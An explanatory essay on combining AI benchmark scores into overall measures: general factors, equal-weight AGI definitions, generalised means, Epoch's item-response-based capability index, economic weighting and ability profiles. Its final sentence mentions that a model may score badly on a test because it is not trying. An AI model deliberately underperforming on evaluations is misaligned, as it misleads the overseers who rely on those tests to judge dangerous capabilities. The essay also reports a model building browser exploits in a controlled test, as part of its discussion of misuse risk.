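People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, $g$. The same statistics work on models. If $n$ tests all correlate at $r$, the best single summary accounts for a share $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ of the variation. Ten tests that correlate at 0.78 would give 80%.

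*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a share of about that size in roughly 100 public models, and three components together covered about 97%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and also found positive correlations throughout and a strong general factor. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) needed three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) to explain 82% of the variation among 29 models on 27 tasks.

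These samples mix small, weak models with large, strong ones, which pushes the correlations up. Many public models are also adjusted copies of a few originals, so the 591 models amount to far fewer than 591 independent cases.

Models at the top of the scale also differ in other ways. Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a second pattern in data from the research group Epoch AI. Models that scored high on this pattern, notably Anthropic's Claude models, were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. A similar split appeared in 2026, when Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general scale but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

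A general factor also doesn't show that models have one general ability. Richer households tend to own more rooms, cars and shoes, so possessions have a strong general factor too, but buying a car doesn't give anyone another room. A developer with a larger budget can improve a model's mathematics and its translation separately, and the scores will correlate even if neither skill helps the other. To distinguish a general ability from separate improvements, researchers would have to train a model on one skill and see whether the other improved.

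Benchmark names are a poor guide to what the factors mean, since a test labeled as a reasoning test may depend mostly on knowledge. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, examines benchmarks question by question instead of relying on their labels. Methods of this type score each model on several abilities and estimate how much each question depends on each ability.

### Ten equal abilities

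*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) contains the best-known equal weighting. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
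|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

The list comes from a theory of human abilities, so nobody picked the abilities to suit a particular model. But the effect of weighting them equally depends on how the theory divides them up. Three of the ten abilities involve memory. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one ability, there would be nine, and GPT-5 would score 61%. Psychologists also drew up the list by studying how people differ from one another, so it may leave out things that nearly everyone can do but machines can't.

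### Penalising weak spots

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this can mislead, since a system with 90% overall that could store no new memories would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore uses generalised means:

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on ability $i$, from 0 to 1. At $p=1$ the formula is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. If one agent scores 1 and 0.1 on two abilities and another scores 0.5 on both, the first has the higher ordinary average (0.55 to 0.50), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.50 to 0.32).

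On the ten abilities above, GPT-5's score falls from 57% at $p=1$ to 49% at $p=0.5$, and to zero on the geometric mean, because it scores zero on long-term memory. Fourati averages the results from $p=-1$ to $p=1$, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The geometric mean suits cases where every ability is necessary, as a car needs both an engine and wheels, because a zero on any one ability makes the overall score zero. Another advantage is that doubling everyone's scores on one test doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking depends less on how each test happens to be scaled. But the choice of abilities matters far more than it does under an ordinary average. Adding smell to the list would give every language model an overall score of zero, so they would all tie. Under an ordinary average, adding a doubtful ability lowers a model's score by at most that ability's share of the weight.

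Better models still perform unevenly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, even on a definition restricted to intellectual work at a computer. Mollick finds that it is often as good as an expert but still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, has no weights set by hand. Epoch AI treats each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty as unknown numbers on a single scale and estimates them all at once. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. In the form that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

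$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, so a model scores 88% when its capability is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model P scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, so the hard one is 20 points harder. Model Q was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 20 points below P. Model R was tested only on the hard one and scored 88%, which puts it 20 points above P. R is therefore 40 points above Q. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach and used it to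 forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. Artificial Analysis says its Progress Index also uses item response theory.

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 174 should score about 60% and one at 164 about 35%. Lee's figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 may not be directly comparable with this record, because Epoch has changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version estimates uncertainty better.

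The ECI does have weights, but they are hidden in the fit. Epoch AI describes them as weighting tasks by difficulty, which is only roughly right. Epoch assumes that a benchmark's noise is greatest near a score of 50%, where it has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$. It follows that a benchmark's influence on the estimate of a model's capability is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

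A benchmark therefore has more influence if it has a steep slope and little noise, and if the model scores near 50% on it, so the weights differ between weak and strong models. In an example from Epoch, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If they are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML for a model at 145.4. For a model at 174, which should score almost 100% on ARC-AGI, WeirdML has about five times the influence of ARC-AGI.

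That is sensible, since we learn little about a strong model from a test that is far too easy. But the formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch lowers any score above 99.9%, including perfect scores, to 99.9%. On the ARC-AGI curve alone, a score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. The full fit reduces this difference by combining many scores, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off still affects the index.

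The result also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. If most of them test code and mathematics, the capability that best explains the scores will lean towards code and mathematics, and a benchmark that doesn't follow the common pattern will look noisy and have less influence. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being strong in its own field.

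*General capability*, a forum post, also objects that the distances on the scale come from the modelling assumptions. The post compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. A different curve could fit the scores and keep the models in the same order, but change the gaps between them. Claims that progress has sped up depend on the size of those gaps.

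### Weighting by economic value

Another approach is to weight tasks by what they are worth, but "worth" can be defined in several ways. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, took its tasks from occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), writing for the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake. They argue that the most expensive models are already not worth their price for many jobs. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

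The two approaches can produce opposite weights. Suppose bookkeeping is worth $800 million a year and chip design $200 million. Weights based on total value are 0.8 and 0.2. But if existing models already do bookkeeping well, a better model might add $10 million in bookkeeping and $40 million in chip design, so weights based on added value are 0.2 and 0.8. By the earlier formula, the rankings from the two sets of weights correlate at 0.92 if the skills are closely related and 0.47 if they are unrelated.

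Weights based on added value suit someone deciding whether to buy the newest model. They are bad for tracking progress over decades, since a task loses its weight as soon as machines master it. Both kinds also leave out unpaid work and give the most weight to whatever people with money want done.

### Profiles instead of totals

A tester can also choose not to combine scores at all. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds, where it fails or how well its abilities carry over to other tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to answer those questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

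They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model use them to rate the questions in 63 tasks. For each of 15 models, they then measured how its success rate falls as each demand rises. A model's ability on each rubric's scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so each model gets a profile of 18 numbers. They also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, and these predictions were better than those from the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

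That prediction is a real test of the method, of a kind that leaderboard totals rarely get. A profile also lets users choose their own weights. Someone who needs contracts checked can compare the demands of that work with the relevant parts of each model's profile. Zhou and colleagues still had to decide on 18 scales and define the levels on each, but anyone who disagrees can see those choices, which a total would hide.

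### One number or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces disagreements like this to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single universal capacity, so systems can be ranked by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its own setting, and that a total across them is meaningless. Some groups, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch, fall between the two views and report both separate scores for each field and an overall ranking.

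Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works very well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where other animals steer by landmarks. Realists reply that the ant and the forest animals solve the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that it is one problem only because an observer describes it that way.

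Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word stops distinguishing anything. Some comparisons also seem possible without a theory of universal intelligence, such as calling Claude Opus 5.5 more capable than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. In October, Opus scored 59% on the index's test of scientific work and Haiku scored 20%, with overall scores of 58 and 36.

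Oldenburg and colleagues count Legg and Hutter as realists because their formula adds up performance across environments. But adding up performance requires only that success in different tasks can be measured on one scale, even if different processes produce it. Legg and Hutter themselves said they wouldn't care if a machine used a gigantic lookup table. A pluralist about how minds work could consistently use an average to choose a supplier.

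The practical argument for a single score is that it helps people decide which model to buy or judge whether progress is speeding up. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not suit every use but considers it the most useful overall comparison available. When one model beats another on nearly every test, averaging the results loses little information. A single score is also harder to cherry-pick than a list of 40 results, in which any developer can find one to advertise.

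The case against averaging is strongest when someone treats a model's rank as proof that it is ready for a job, because even the top-ranked model may not be good enough. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two named in the title, which top the ECI.

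### When one high score matters more than the mean

Low scores matter to someone who wants a model for general work, but high scores matter more to someone worried about misuse. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on a test of designing cyberattacks and 0.1 on nine other tests, while model B scores 0.3 on all ten. The averages are 0.18 and 0.30, so B looks more capable, but A is the one that could do serious harm. Raising $p$ in Fourati's formula, rather than lowering it, gives high scores more weight. At $p=10$, A scores about 0.71 and B still scores 0.30. As $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the model's highest score.

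In 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 tied for first place on the October version of the Intelligence Index among models whose weights anyone could download, but its score of 32 was 26 points behind the overall leader. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, the same model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A regulator who examined only models near the top of the index would have missed GLM-5.3.

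Some testers therefore measure particular capabilities separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, tests skills that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also getting harder to measure. METR's approach doesn't quite fit Oldenburg and colleagues' claim that realists worry about superintelligence while pluralists worry about separate threats in separate fields, because someone who fears superintelligence most still has good reason to test research skills on their own.

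Taking the highest score can also be a mistake. An attack on a power station might require finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. If a model must do all of this alone and succeeds at the three steps 90%, 90% and 5% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole attack works only about 4% of the time, mainly because of the weakest step. But if a skilled criminal can take over the third step and succeed half the time, the attack works about 40% of the time. So a tester has to consider the steps within each threat, including who might help with them, and then look for the most serious threat instead of averaging across threats.

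A general score can still help show when a model should be retested for dangerous abilities. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model that gains ten points on the ECI has probably improved at some dangerous things too. A steady score is much weaker evidence of safety, because a developer can train a model heavily in one field without changing the total much, and a model may do badly on a test because it isn't trying.
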